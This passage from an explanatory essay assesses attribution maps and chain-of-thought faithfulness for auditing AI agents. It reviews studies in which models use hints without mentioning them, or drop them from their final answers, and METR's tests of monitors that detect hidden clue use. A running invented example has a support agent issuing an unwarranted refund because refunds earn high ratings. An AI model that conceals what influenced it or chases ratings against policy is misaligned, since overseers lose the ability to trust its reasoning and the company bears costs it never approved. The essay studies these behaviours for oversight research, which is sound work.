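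DeepSeek-R1's rate in this study was 74.8 per cent, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard of disclosure, so the higher rate isn't evidence that models have become more open. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, since Young compared each hinted answer with only one answer given without a hint. None of these tests involved an agent working over many steps.

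Models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A simple keyword search found a reference to it in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress any acknowledgement of the hint, but answers to multiple-choice questions may leave it out just because they are short. In either case, someone who saw only the agent's message to the customer would probably learn little about the role of the memory.

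### Omission and incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint without being false. A short text can't describe everything that happened in a large parallel computation, so they think many omissions show that an explanation is incomplete. They tested three models with three to eight billion parameters. They drew 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint.

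For the professor's opinion, this chance rose to almost 0.9 at *k* = 16 for one model and stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual markers, it hardly rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as evidence of incompleteness, but the measure rises with *k* whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally. If each response has an independent chance *p* of mentioning it, the result is

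1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.13 and *k* = 16, the probability that at least one response mentions the hint is 0.89, although 87 per cent of responses omit it. The result therefore doesn't show that any particular text was merely incomplete. Sampling C7 sixteen times would still be useful, because a few versions might mention the ratings and suggest what to test.

Their other finding is more important for traced maps. They used a method that separates direct from indirect effects and found that a hint can influence the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions it. Similarly, the memory could lead the agent to dwell on the customer's long wait, and that argument could lead to the refund. The path C8 → C7 → C6 would then be correct even though C7 doesn't mention ratings.

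### When the model has to write its reasoning down

The research organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that omissions are most likely when a model can use a hint without written reasoning. For example, a model doesn't need to work anything out to use the statement that a professor prefers answer A. To test its claim, METR gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from the answer itself to puzzles that took several steps, and METR measured how often each model could solve a clue without writing anything first.

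In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three in which the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the steps for working it out. A separate model, given the reasoning but not the clue, flagged 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. Even so, if only one run in a hundred used a clue, about four out of five flags would be wrong.

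METR needed an unusual prompt to get these results because, without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time. The prompt may also have made the models more open about using clues. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

METR's standard also allows a model to give a false source. In one of its examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This counts as faithful under the looser of METR's two definitions because the calculation is visible. An attribution map could identify the clue as the source of the numbers.

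The memory in the refund run is more like the professor's opinion than a puzzle, because the model can use the fact that refunds earn high ratings without working anything out. So if the ratings don't appear in C7, that is only weak evidence that they didn't influence the model. If the agent had to combine several policy clauses with delivery dates to decide whether a refund was allowed, those steps would be much more likely to appear in its reasoning.

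### What the scores leave out

A map explains the action the agent took, so it can miss the reasons for rejecting others. Suppose the policy forbids vouchers, and the agent would otherwise have offered one. A map that compares the refund with a status report might give the policy almost no credit, even though the policy is why the customer didn't receive a voucher. To discover this, the investigator would have to think of using the voucher as the contrast. Resampling C7 can suggest such alternatives, because the agent may consider them in some of the new thoughts.

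A map also can't show the effects of training, because it attributes the model's output only to text in the context. In Young's experiment, which gave both models the same questions and hints, Qwen3.5-27B switched to the hinted answer in 44.6 per cent of runs on average and MiniMax-M2.5 in 20.2 per cent. Maps of their prompts might highlight the same hint without explaining why one model followed it more than twice as often. If a company suspects that training made its agent too eager to please, it could give the same refund context to an earlier version of the model and compare the refund rates.

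Separate scores also don't show how sources work together. In the invented example below, the delay and the memory have the same Shapley values in both cases. In the first case, the agent seldom issues a refund unless both are present. In the second, each raises the refund rate independently.

| Information available to the agent at C7 | Refunds if both are needed (%) | Refunds if each adds separately (%) |
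|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 8 |
| Delay only | 10 | 32 |
| Memory only | 12 | 34 |
| Both | 58 | 58 |
| **Shapley value of the delay** | **24** | **24** |
| **Shapley value of the memory** | **26** | **26** |

Deleting the memory would cut the refund rate to 10 per cent in the first case but only to 32 per cent in the second. Leave-one-out scores would be larger in the first case, but converting them to shares would remove the difference. The investigator needs the refund rates for all four contexts to see how the sources combine.

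### Comparing attribution with a diagnosis of the whole run

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) claim that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose failures in agents' runs, and that checking the whole run against a list of rules works better. Their experiments don't test the maps described here. They first applied attribution to classifiers that sorted job advertisements into IT and other jobs. For the simpler classifier, word rankings stayed similar after slight changes to the text, with a correlation of 0.86.

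For agents, Chaduvula and colleagues used 50 runs on TAU-bench Airline, a set of customer-service tasks, and 33 on AssistantBench, which requires searching the web. They used Docent to have GPT-5 read each run and mark which of six rules the agent had broken, such as keeping track of the current state of the task. They then trained a simple formula to predict success from these yes-or-no labels, and used Shapley values to find which labels affected the prediction most. The Shapley values explain the formula's predictions and were not computed for the text that the agents had read or written.

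In the airline tasks, the judge found state-tracking errors in 52.6 per cent of failed runs and 19.4 per cent of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5 per cent of runs with such an error and 73.5 per cent of runs without one. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper's summary of the same benchmark lists 22 failures and 28 successes. Even with the first set of counts, the evidence is modest, because an exact test for this rule gives a p-value of about 0.03 before correcting for the six rules tested.

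The AssistantBench results are weaker evidence because only two runs succeeded. Chaduvula and colleagues describe a poor choice of tool as a decisive kind of error, and the judge found it in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. But if the 15 errors had been distributed at random among the 33 runs, there would still have been a 29 per cent chance that neither success contained one.

Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the judge and mainly support conclusions about correlation. Their approach can still show whether the agent broke a rule, which attribution can't. In the refund run, a judge given the policy could report that the policy doesn't cover a two-day delay. A map could then help find what led the agent to issue the refund anyway.

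### How explanations affect people's judgement

A map is useful only if people draw better conclusions with it. Two user studies from 2026 tested related displays, but neither showed people an attribution heatmap, so their results apply to maps only by analogy.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested how well 50 people could find errors in reasoning presented in six formats. Participants did best with plain step-by-step text, where they found the exact location of an error in 95.5 per cent of cases and wrongly reported an error in 7.7 per cent of correct texts. For a format that states a plan before carrying it out, the figures were 57.1 and 19.2 per cent. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan format (13, against 11 for step-by-step text).

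The difference in false alarms may be due to chance, since the percentages would fit 2 and 5 mistakes in 26 answers. The gap in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance. Participants also showed little agreement about which step had led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats. A heatmap might help by directing readers to the same step, but if it highlighted the wrong one, they could all make the same mistake.

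In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) divided 125 people into five groups and asked them to judge answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often people accepted them.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
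| The model's reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more right answers when they saw the model's own reasoning, and accepted wrong answers about as often as before. For this kind of reasoning, the figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

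Their results on perceived helpfulness are a clearer warning. People said that 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments helped to show how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments after seeing the answers. They said the same of 56.5 per cent of the AI's own reasoning. When they found the AI's own reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers but judged only 56 per cent correctly. A map that makes the refund seem easy to understand could likewise increase an auditor's confidence without improving the auditor's judgement. Showing a rival explanation beside the map might help, but this would need testing.

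### The case for using maps anyway

Defenders of attribution maps can accept most of these limits, because a map can save work without being a full explanation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* recommends using maps to form hypotheses, and Chaduvula and colleagues also see a role for attribution as a summary alongside their own method. In the refund run, a high score for C6 gives the investigator a reason to edit the memory first. That edit tests the prediction that refunds will fall if the ratings change.

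Testing only the components that the map ranks highest can save many continuations in a long run. With 40 components, resampling the agent 100 times after editing each one would take 4,000 continuations, compared with 500 for the top five. However, nobody has established how often the top five include the component that caused the action.

The investigator should therefore decide in advance what result would count against the map. If editing the top five components, one at a time and then together, leaves the refund rate near 58 per cent, the cause is probably a passage that the map ranked lower or the model's training.
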